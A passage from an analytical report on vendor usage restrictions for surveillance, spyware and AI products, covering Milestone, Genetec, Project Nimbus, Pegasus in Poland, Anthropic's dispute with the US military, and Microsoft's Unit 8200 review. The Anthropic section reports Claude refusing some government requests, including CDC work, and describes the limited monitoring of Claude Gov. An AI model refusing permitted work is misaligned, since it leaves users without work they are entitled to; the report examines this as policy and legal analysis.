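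Landasoft opened accounts with Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in 2018. Amazon said that Landasoft used its services very little, for a short time, and not for the Xinjiang software. Microsoft said that Landasoft had signed up through a self-service portal, since retired, and that any Landasoft data had been deleted. Customers who sign up this way don't deal with a salesperson who might ask what the account is for.

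Classified Chinese blueprints show that in 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor, on the second phase of the "Golden Shield", China's main policing system. One blueprint listed "Consolidate Communist Party rule" as an aim. IBM calls any such dealings "old, stale interactions" and says that it knows of no current abuse and that any abuse would be outside its control. It suspended business with Huadi in 2019. A maker that deals only with an integrator may not know what its products are used for, but IBM probably knew the system's purpose if it helped to design the system.

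AP found that contracts to maintain older equipment and software from IBM, Dell, HP, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft are still common in Chinese policing, and third parties often hold them. The makers can therefore lose even the contact they would have had through repairs.

### Milestone's human-rights clause

Milestone, the Danish maker of XProtect, says in *Responsible technology* that its licences have contained a human-rights clause since 2009 and a "Copenhagen Clause" since 2019. The human-rights restriction on use appears under "Prohibited Use" in the *Milestone End-user License Agreement* (2025). The Copenhagen Clause refers to a 2017 declaration on technology and ethics, and only encourages Milestone's partners to sign it and adopt a similar clause.

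Milestone's licence does not cover any use connected with a violation of human rights under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or regional equivalents such as the EU Charter. A breach ends the whole licence immediately and without notice, and any further use is unlawful. Milestone's older *User License Agreement for MilestoneSystems.VideoOS. MIP SDK Packages* mentioned only the Universal Declaration. The newer wording also lets Milestone end a licence after investigating and upholding a complaint, and the 2026 version keeps both provisions.

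Milestone sells through distributors and partners, but it reasonably addresses the problem of privity by contracting directly with the final user. Anyone who installs the product for someone else must first get that customer to accept the licence, and Milestone Systems' *Milestone Partner Program Terms and Conditions* bars a partner from installing it if the customer refuses. Milestone also reserves the right to verify each end user before granting a licence, partly for human-rights checks. On paper, this is far better than Blue Coat's position in Syria, where it had a contract only with the distributor.

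A police force may accept the clause without anyone there having read it. The licence allows a dealer to accept on the customer's behalf, and a system administrator to accept the terms of later updates for the whole organisation. Officers in the command centre may never see the terms.

When a customer activates a licence, Milestone receives the server's internet address, the number of devices, and the maker, name and version of any connected third-party application. The application data could be very useful because it could reveal a facial-recognition add-on, which changes what ordinary video software can do. But the licence says Milestone will use this data for statistics and analysis, and does not mention checking for prohibited use. Milestone has no independent access to the video, and the partner handles first-line support, as Computerlinks did for Blue Coat.

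Milestone Systems' *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) states that where Milestone does not control the environment in which its AI runs, it depends on its own due-diligence process and on what partners and customers report. The partner terms let Milestone audit its partners, but not the police forces they supply. Milestone therefore relies partly on the customers most likely to break the clause to report on their own compliance.

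There seems to be no public case of Milestone ending a licence under its human-rights clause. This is weak evidence that it never has, since a company has little reason to announce that its product was used for repression. Milestone's sales in Iran are stronger evidence of the clause's limits, because they continued for ten years after the clause entered its licences and stopped in 2019.

Genetec, a Canadian company, requires users of its software to act "in compliance with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights". In December 2024 two campaign groups, Justice for Iran and Justice Beyond Borders, complained that three Iranian companies were offering Genetec products. They took the complaint to a Canadian government office that promotes the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Genetec replied that it had stopped selling hardware in Iran in 2014 and software in 2018. It said that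 the three companies were falsely presenting themselves as its partners, and that some firms in Iran sold counterfeit copies.

The partner certificates that the campaigners had found online had expired. Canada's National Contact Point (2025), which handled the complaint, judged the claim of continuing sales too poorly supported to pursue and made no finding on whether Genetec had followed the guidelines. It does not conduct its own in-depth investigations. Justice for Iran argues that companies cannot rely solely on indirect distribution in high-risk countries and must check their distributors too.

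If Genetec is right about the counterfeits, no licence clause can fix the problem, because users of pirated copies never accepted the licence. The office recommended that Genetec set out its human-rights commitments in one public document. Genetec published one, and Canada's National Contact Point (2026) closed the case more than a year after the complaint, with the improved policy statement as the recorded outcome.

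### Vendors that wrote no rule

Milestone and Genetec tried to rule out repression, but other suppliers advertised it, or something close to it. Kang found three examples. In 2019 Dell and a Chinese surveillance firm promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition" on Dell's official WeChat account. In 2022 Seagate wrote that it sold hard drives for AI video systems that help Chinese police "control key persons", a term for people on official blacklists. A 2008 Cisco presentation said that the company's products could identify over 90 per cent of online material from Falun Gong, a banned religious group. Dell and Cisco told AP that they follow export-control policies, and Seagate said that it obeys the law where it operates. Cisco also disputes the allegations of Falun Gong followers who sued it, and warns of lawsuits over "legal exports of off-the-shelf goods".

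These companies had no usage restriction for an integrator to remove, or at least none that their own sales staff respected. The limits that did exist came from governments and had gaps. The United States banned exports of military and police equipment to China after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, but the ban does not account for newer technology or general-purpose products that police can also use.

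The same question applies to the Chinese companies that now supply safe-city equipment abroad. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the digital rights group Access Now has alleged that Huawei, Dahua and Hikvision were selling camera systems with facial recognition that operated in at least ten cities in Myanmar. Access Now objected to the supply itself, whether or not Myanmar's authorities had broken a condition of sale. When a company sells facial recognition to a government as a finished package, surveillance is the intended use. If a vendor has set no restrictions on use, passing the product through an integrator cannot remove any.

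Outside governments have tried to fill the gap with sanctions, but these work poorly when a system is already in place or a supplier is easy to replace. Kondi found that Hikvision and Uniview, both under US sanctions, are still major makers of the equipment that Chinese police buy. She argues that as China's own industry grows, controls that name only foreign manufacturers cover a shrinking share of the market, and that governments should also target distributors and final users. Venezuela's surveillance network also runs on Chinese technology. In *US inherits Venezuelan surveillance built on banned Chinese tech and AI*, Collins (2026) reports no sign of a switch even after the United States had in effect inherited the network, and says the country's new president had wanted to add Chinese AI.

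## Government buyers that refuse or rewrite the vendor's terms

In the cases so far, someone between the vendor and the final user hid, lost or replaced the restriction. A government buyer can also remove it openly. It can insist on its own contract, sign the vendor's terms but decide for itself what they allow, or use its legal powers against a vendor that won't give way. Customer checks don't help here, because the vendor already knows who the buyer is.

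### Project Nimbus and the adjusted terms

In 2021 Israel awarded Google and Amazon Project Nimbus, a joint $1.2 billion contract to supply its government and military with cloud computing and AI services. Google's standard cloud terms prohibit "invasive" uses and any use that can cause death, serious harm or injury. In 2024 a Google spokesperson told Wired and Time that the ministries using Nimbus had agreed to comply with the company's terms of service and acceptable-use policy.

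The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* quotes a 63-page overview from the Israeli government's contracting portal. According to the overview, Israel adjusted Google's and Amazon's service agreements, and the adjusted terms are "the only terms that shall apply" to the cloud services. The finance ministry refused to release the adjusted terms, calling them confidential.

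The spokesperson would be nearly right if the adjusted terms repeated most of Google's prohibitions, but that seems unlikely because the overview also lets the government make any use of any service in the supplier's catalogue. Another Nimbus document covers a marketplace through which Google hosts other companies' software for Israeli agencies. It rules out restrictions of any kind there, "including 'permitted use' rules". A small software company selling through the marketplace could therefore lose its own acceptable-use policy under a deal it did not help negotiate.

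In December 2020 one of Google's lawyers, Edward du Boulay, warned executives by email that winning the bid would mean accepting "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". Israel could change the contract unilaterally, and Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages over breaches of the permitted uses. He also wrote that the business believed this was then the largest government purchase of public cloud services in the world, which helps to explain why Google went ahead.

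In October 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the contract also bars Google and Amazon from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel breaches their terms of service, and that either company would face financial penalties and legal action for cutting off access. If the report is right, this term matters more than the missing list of forbidden uses, because Google and Amazon would have given up the right to suspend a customer for misuse, which NSO retains with Pegasus. Microsoft, which did not win the Nimbus contract, was able to withdraw some services from an Israeli military unit in 2025.

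Google spokesman Atle Erlingsson told The Intercept that the company had been clear about the terms governing Nimbus and that "Nothing has changed", but would not discuss the separate adjusted policy. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told employees that Nimbus was not designed for classified military work, but Israel's finance ministry had announced in 2021 that the deal would serve the country's "defense establishment". Amazon has mostly stayed silent. Its reply to the Guardian covered how it handles legal orders for customer data but not whether it could cut off a customer.

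### Pegasus in Poland and the meaning of "serious crime"

A government buyer can also accept the vendor's terms and still control how they apply. NSO's customers promise to use Pegasus only for the "legitimate and lawful" prevention and investigation of terrorism and serious crime, but each customer's own law determines what is lawful, and its own investigators decide whom to suspect.

Buyers make a similar promise to Israel in an end-user certificate. In December 2021, after a year of scandals over Pegasus, Israel's defence ministry tightened the certificate. It defined serious crimes as those carrying at least six years in prison, and it stated that voicing an opinion or criticism was neither terrorism nor serious crime. This was an improvement, but a government can still make more offences count as serious crimes by raising their sentences.

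Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau bought Pegasus in 2017 through the Polish reseller MATIC. NSO's permitted-purpose clause ruled out very little of the bureau's ordinary work, because NSO counts financial crime as serious crime and investigating financial crime is much of what the bureau does.

In December 2021 Citizen Lab found that Pegasus had repeatedly infected the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, a senator who had run the main opposition party's campaign in the 2019 parliamentary election. At the time of the infections, investigators were looking into false invoices at a town hall where Brejza's father was mayor. Investigating fraud was nominally a permitted purpose under NSO's terms. NSO also forbids targeting people for their political opinions, but to enforce that rule it would have had to show that the fraud inquiry was a pretext. Polish officials maintained that courts had authorised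 any such surveillance.

A committee of Poland's Senate, which the opposition then controlled, concluded in 2023 that the purchase and use of Pegasus had been unlawful. After the government changed that December, the lower house set up its own committee to investigate. In April 2024 the new prosecutor general, Adam Bodnar, reported that the security services had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. As in Ghana, the inquiries have mainly concerned domestic law and public money, not the bureau's promise to NSO. They also came years after the surveillance. A clause that permits any lawful use gives little protection while the people conducting the surveillance also interpret the law.

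### How Claude reached the US military

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, is the best-documented case of a state refusing an AI developer's terms. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out which facts both sides accept.

The military first got Claude through other companies rather than directly from Anthropic. In November 2024 Anthropic announced that it would supply Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir, which sells data-analysis platforms to armed forces, with Claude running on Amazon's cloud. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through partner platforms. The companies running those platforms accepted a usage policy much looser than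 the public one. It permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic could not enforce these prohibitions technically. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see these scores, read the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. Judge Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit". In this respect Anthropic was closer to NSO, which has to ask its customers for their logs, than to a developer that hosts its own model.

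The restrictions caused no recorded trouble at first. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. In August, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main purchasing agency, agreed to make Claude available to all three branches of government.

### "Any lawful use"

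In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and to let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Vendors normally want flow-down clauses to extend their prohibitions to every company down the chain, but here the buyer wanted its exemption from those prohibitions to extend to its contractors and subcontractors.

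In a memorandum on AI strategy on 9 January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. A developer that signs such a contract gives up its own list of forbidden uses and relies on the law alone to rule them out.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to the department's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael. Amodei argued that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user had intended. Anthropic also believed that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Amodei presented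 both limits as based on knowledge of the product, not as second-guessing of military operations, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a prohibited use. He later described this as demanding an approval role in the operational chain of decisions. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the usage policy itself. Still, a commander might reasonably object to phoning a supplier during an operation, even if Anthropic meant this as a concession.

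Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to supply what national defence needs, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. As Judge Lin pointed out, the first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

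OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. This limit mostly repeats rules the government already has to follow, some of which the department can change itself. OpenAI also kept its own safety checks on the models, which may matter more than the agreement's wording. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater", though he runs a competitor and was not a neutral judge.

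Civilian purchasing moved in the same direction in March 2026, when the GSA proposed a clause that would require AI suppliers to grant the government an irrevocable licence for any lawful purpose. The clause would apply to agencies with no military role, and it would also weaken the vendor's right to end a customer's access.

### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

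A memo of 5 March gave the department's offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems and required them to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts with defence companies. The ban began to spread through the supply chain within days, because contractors depend on the department for income and can lose it by disobeying. In the Syrian and Iranian cases, by contrast, vendors' rules rarely got past the first intermediary.

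More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated it could lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers linked to the department, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026.

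Michael set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an operation that he said the contract clearly permitted.

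This last complaint matters for any vendor that sells through intermediaries. An Anthropic executive had commented on the operation to another company, which supplied the department with operational software. It is unclear from the record whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task, doubted its legality or had some other concern. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. Blue Coat and Hacking Team failed to ask intermediaries searching questions about how customers were using their products. If Anthropic was asking such a question, it became evidence against the company.

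Negotiations continued. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said "we are very close here".

### Two courts and two statutes

The department had based its designation on two separate laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond before acting. The government argued that it would have acted the same way over Anthropic's refusal of the contract term even if the company had kept quiet. She rejected this because Anthropic had held to the same restrictions for two years while receiving clearances and praise,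 and officials raised the idea of a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public.

Judge Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit section 3252 of the US military code, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and accepted that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining worry was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that Anthropic welcomed the decision and that the government was expected to appeal.

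The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchasing during a war. On 25 September it upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one.

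The 2018 law has looser wording, and much of the outcome depended on it. The law covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean only to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and "deny" to mean only to decline to grant it. Bad motives were not required, so the court could look at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA is a trade association of technology companies that supported Anthropic in court, but its article quotes the majority at length.

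In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. Those incidents and the dispute over the overseas operation left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

Judge Lin had considered one such case and given it little weight. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem, and there was no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. Katsas has a point that a trained model can refuse a task whatever the contract permits. But this is true of every developer's model, and the government had accepted in California that Claude was no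 riskier than the others. Anthropic differed mainly in stating its limits openly and refusing to drop them, so other vendors have reason to worry about the ruling.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the same statute as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a contractual restriction that the department considers unreasonable would count as a definite risk, not just a possible one.

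The judges also disagreed about whether Anthropic was punished for its speech. The D.C. Circuit held that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for advocating AI regulation. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), an article on the legal blog Dorf on Law written months before either final ruling, likewise treats the refusal as principled but not as speech. It leaves room for an exception, because the Supreme Court in *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* protected a designer from having to create expression to order, and a language model is in a sense built out of expression. Özden's *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (2026) develops this into a separate argument that Anthropic could have used. It would protect vendors better than a retaliation claim because it would cover a company that refused quietly. But neither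 ruling rests on it, and it might not help a camera or chip maker.

### Since the appeal ruling

The department has been replacing Claude in any case. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials expected in September to have moved all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Other parts of the government kept working with the company. Anthropic had briefed several agencies on its Mythos model in the spring, and news reports cited by Judge Lin described the National Security Agency and NASA starting to use it.

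On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026) reports that 17 former US officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

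Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary definition even though Congress's own statements described a narrower threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are little evidence for a forecast. The rehearing request was still pending in mid-November.

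### Who should decide which uses are allowed

The government's argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law and judges can enforce it, but the public has no comparable control over a company's board. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, makes a more moderate case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but if it supplies something a mission depends on, the department must know which lawful uses it will permit.

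Some people who distrust the Pentagon also have doubts about limits set by private companies. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls such limits "reverse regulation", meaning companies set the terms on which public institutions may use a technology. The article accepts that these restrictions are generally legal and common, but raises concerns about companies using their leverage to settle basic questions of privacy and national security. Today's restriction may protect citizens from surveillance, but another supplier could use the same freedom to stop a government from defending an ally.

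A military system may combine several vendors' models, each with its own list of forbidden uses. An officer cannot reasonably compare the lists during an operation, and people could die if a model refuses a request at the wrong moment.

The case for the vendor starts with its freedom to choose what business it does. Refusing to sell for a certain purpose does not stop the government from pursuing it, and Hegseth himself said that other suppliers were available. The developer also knows how its product fails. If it believes that a model cannot reliably choose targets, selling it for that purpose could be reckless even where the law allows it. In its opening brief to the D.C. Circuit, quoted by MLex, Anthropic stressed that Hegseth had found no plot, malicious code or hidden access, and said the dispute concerned "two narrow contractual restrictions".

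Limiting use to what is "lawful" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. An agency usually makes the first judgement about whether its own actions are legal, and in intelligence work outsiders may never learn of them. Polish officials considered their use of Pegasus lawful, but a Senate committee later concluded otherwise. Laws can also become outdated as technology changes. Buying commercial data about citizens one record at a time may be legal on the assumption that nobody could combine millions of records, which AI now makes easy.

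The government's objection to vendor control is strong when the supplier decides case by case, because a commander cannot plan around that. It is weaker when both sides agree on a short, fixed list before signing, since the buyer knows what it is getting and can go elsewhere. Anthropic's two prohibitions were mostly of this second kind, though the alleged offer to grant exceptions by telephone was not. Competition also matters, because a refusal by the only supplier of a vital capability would amount to a veto. Vendors collectively lose the ability to refuse if they all have to accept "any lawful use".

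The democratic argument also does not justify everything the government did. It supports choosing another supplier, and perhaps keeping Claude out of military systems that depend on it, but it does not justify making a company that sells boots to the military stop using Claude in its accounts department.

### What the rulings settle

Anthropic never disputed that the department may stop buying Claude, and Judge Lin's orders left the department free to choose another supplier, provided it did so lawfully. Neither court ordered Anthropic to remove a restriction or held that such restrictions are void. A developer can still refuse to sell to a government for uses it opposes, if it can bear the loss of business.

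The government cannot currently enforce its wider boycott because Judge Lin struck down both Hegseth's order and the designation under section 3252. But the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, and that law lets the department bar a supplier from subcontracts as well as direct contracts. An integrator working for the department therefore has reason to leave Claude out of what it builds. A higher court could change either result.

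Courts have yet to decide how far the 2018 law reaches. CCIA fears that it now covers the open and legitimate licence terms found in many technology products. The statute requires an agency head to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the D.C. Circuit accepted such a finding about a vendor that had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions on the department's systems. A vendor that can enforce its restrictions may look even riskier.

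Nobody showed in either case that the department had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous killing, so the courts never had to decide what Anthropic could do about such a breach. Because a contractor stood between Anthropic and the department, Anthropic might have had a claim only against the contractor.

No court ruled on Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, because he did not carry it out. If a government could lawfully compel a developer to supply its model without restrictions, the developer could not keep those restrictions in place even by refusing to sell.

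## What vendors' audits and investigations find

Anthropic could not read the US military's prompts, so it had little chance of discovering a breach of its rules. Most vendors have more evidence than Anthropic had, and many hold records that could confirm a breach, but they tend not to look in the right place until an outsider tells them what to look for.

### The evidence a vendor can have

The most direct evidence is the customer's log of how it used the product. A Pegasus log records each operator's actions and the phones they targeted, and according to NSO Group's 2023 report no customer can alter or delete it. Such a log could show that a police force had hacked a journalist's phone, but not whether the force's stated reason was honest. In the Polish case, the log would presumably have listed Senator Brejza's phone, and the officers would have cited the fraud inquiry as their reason.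 NSO can open the log only with the customer's permission.

Telemetry, the data a product automatically sends to its maker, does not depend on the customer's cooperation. It can show that a product is running and roughly where, as it could have with Blue Coat's devices in Syria, but it shows little about the user's purpose. Because a cloud company charges by use, its billing records show how much storage and computing a customer buys, of what kind and in which data centre, but not what the files contain.

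Support requests, emails and project documents reveal more about purpose, because customers have to explain what they want built. An engineer who helps a ministry set up a system may know what it is for. The company learns this only if the engineer reports it, and some engineers hold security clearances that may forbid that.

Outsiders can have evidence that the vendor lacks. Researchers can examine the phone of someone who suspects a hack and often identify the spyware, though not always the agency that used it. Journalists sometimes find sources inside the customer's organization. But neither can see the vendor's contracts or bills, so it may take evidence from both outsiders and the vendor to establish what happened.

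### Microsoft's first review of Israeli military use

Microsoft sells Israel's defence ministry software, professional services, Azure cloud storage and computing, and AI services such as translation. The ministry buys on Microsoft's standard terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In early 2025, press reports and some Microsoft employees raised concerns that the Israeli military was using these services to target people in Gaza. Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to help.

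Microsoft (2025) announced in May that the reviewers had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the terms of service. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. The company added that it could not see what customers do with its software on their own servers. It also could not see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply, including Google and Amazon under Project Nimbus.

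These gaps were real, but they do not explain what the review missed, because the recordings that later caused the trouble were on Azure.

### The Guardian's report and the second review

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Calcalist's *Microsoft cuts off Israel's Unit 8200 from cloud services after surveillance revelations* reports that the unit had collected about 8,000 terabytes of recordings and that its unofficial slogan was "a million calls an hour".

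Nine days later Microsoft opened a second review, saying that the article raised "additional and precise allegations". It hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which worked with a technical consulting firm. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's account. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services.

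The investigators worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open the ministry's files. Most of these records presumably already existed in May, when the first review found nothing. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that its sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. A bill for storage in the Netherlands, for example, does not show what the customer is storing there.

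Critics doubt that Microsoft needed to wait for a newspaper report. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, which five campaign groups sent to the company in the spring of 2026, cites leaked internal documents showing that by the end of March 2024 the Israeli military's monthly use of Azure's AI tools was 64 times what it had been in September 2023. Its data on Microsoft's servers had doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes (13,600 terabytes). An army's use would be expected to grow in wartime, so growth alone does not prove a breach. The letter also cites a February 2025 Associated Press report that the military was using Microsoft's AI to transcribe and translate intercepted calls. The first reviewers therefore had a fairly specific lead three months before they reported finding nothing.

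Some Microsoft employees may have known more than the billing records could show. According to the letter, chief executive Satya Nadella approved an agreement with Unit 8200 in November 2021, and Microsoft engineers, some of them former members of the unit, built it a segregated area of Azure with extra security. If so, people inside Microsoft knew that a surveillance unit was preparing to move large amounts of secret material there, and either the first review did not interview them or they did not say what they knew.

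### After Microsoft disabled the services

Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in June 2026. Covington had finished its work after the September announcement without changing its factual findings. Microsoft had also given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was consistent with the terms, but does not say whether or how the ministry replied.

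The data probably survived the cut-off. Microsoft cites press reports that the ministry apparently planned to move it to a competing cloud platform. Access Now and its co-signatories allege that Microsoft helped transfer the data from Europe to Israel before announcing the suspension. In either case, the investigation ended Microsoft's part in storing the recordings, but there is no sign that the surveillance stopped.

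The suspension may also have affected uses that few people would object to. According to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (2026), the suspension has complicated the US prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. He has asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings that prosecutors want to use as evidence.

Microsoft lists five follow-up steps for its dealings with security bodies worldwide, according to *After the Storm over the IDF and 8200* (Adelson, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet. It will strengthen its checks before signing national-security contracts, re-examine how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States, periodically review its acceptable-use policies as circumstances change, and give staff more guidance on applying them. The fifth step is a way for employees to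 report concerns, anonymously if they wish, about how the company develops or deploys technology.

These are sensible changes, and the periodic reviews should help most, because a contract that looked harmless in 2021 could look very different after a war began. Microsoft does not explain why it singled out security clearances. A plausible reason is that employees cleared by a foreign government may know about a project but be unable to tell Microsoft. The changes make it more likely that the company will ask questions early and that employees will speak up, but they don't give it a better view of what customers do with Azure.

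The letter criticized Microsoft for not disclosing which services it had suspended and which were still running. The June account leaves this unclear, referring only to "specified" subscriptions and "specific" services. Neither it nor Smith's message names Unit 8200. Microsoft has also not published Covington's findings in full or said whether it examined the other military units that, according to press reports cited in the letter, use Azure, including an air force unit that manages databases of potential targets. Outsiders therefore know that Microsoft enforced its terms against one unit, but cannot judge whether it enforced them consistently.

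### Customer privacy against oversight

Because of its commitment to privacy, Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and does not open customers' content to investigate them. In the Unit 8200 case, the second rule made the first harder to enforce.

Microsoft has good reasons not to search its customers' files. Customers store confidential material on Azure because they trust the company to leave it alone. If it searched files whenever a newspaper made an allegation, governments would soon press it to search each other's files. Opening the recordings would also have let strangers listen to the private calls of the people the rule against surveillance is supposed to protect.

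The problem is that customers in breach get the same protection as other customers. The people in the recordings also have an interest in privacy, but they have no contract with Microsoft and no say in whether anyone investigates.

Microsoft partly got around this problem by gathering enough evidence from its own business records to justify suspicion, then disabling the services and letting the customer argue that its use was legitimate. A vendor that works this way does not have to prove what is in the files, but it does need a contract that lets it suspend a customer on reasonable suspicion. That is why the reported ban on suspensions in the Nimbus contract matters so much. The drawback is that a vendor may cut off a customer that has done nothing wrong and cannot say so without revealing secrets.

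Similarly, under NSO's contracts, a customer that refuses to open the Pegasus log risks suspension. In its 2021 report, NSO promised to immediately suspend any customer that would not cooperate, but in its 2023 report it wrote only that a refusal "can result in" suspension.

### How NSO investigates its customers

NSO's standard terms make the customer responsible for most of the work of preventing and investigating misuse. An agency must obtain any warrant its own law requires for each use of Pegasus, and written approval from an independent authority. It must also tell NSO immediately if it learns of misuse, set up a complaints procedure, investigate complaints and report the results. NSO can ask for documents and interview key staff. An agency could follow these terms if a single officer misused Pegasus, but if its leaders ordered the misuse, the terms would rely on the agency to report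 itself.

When NSO receives a complaint, its compliance team first checks whether the agency named is a customer and had access to Pegasus at the time. A committee of managers then decides whether to open a full investigation. A lawyer leads the investigation and meets the customer to ask how it chose and authorised the target. The outcome can range from retraining staff to ending the contract. If NSO cannot tell whether misuse occurred, it adds safeguards and continues the contract.

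Most of the people who decide are not independent of the company. In 2023, the board committee overseeing this work consisted of the chief executive, the general counsel, one independent director and two other directors.

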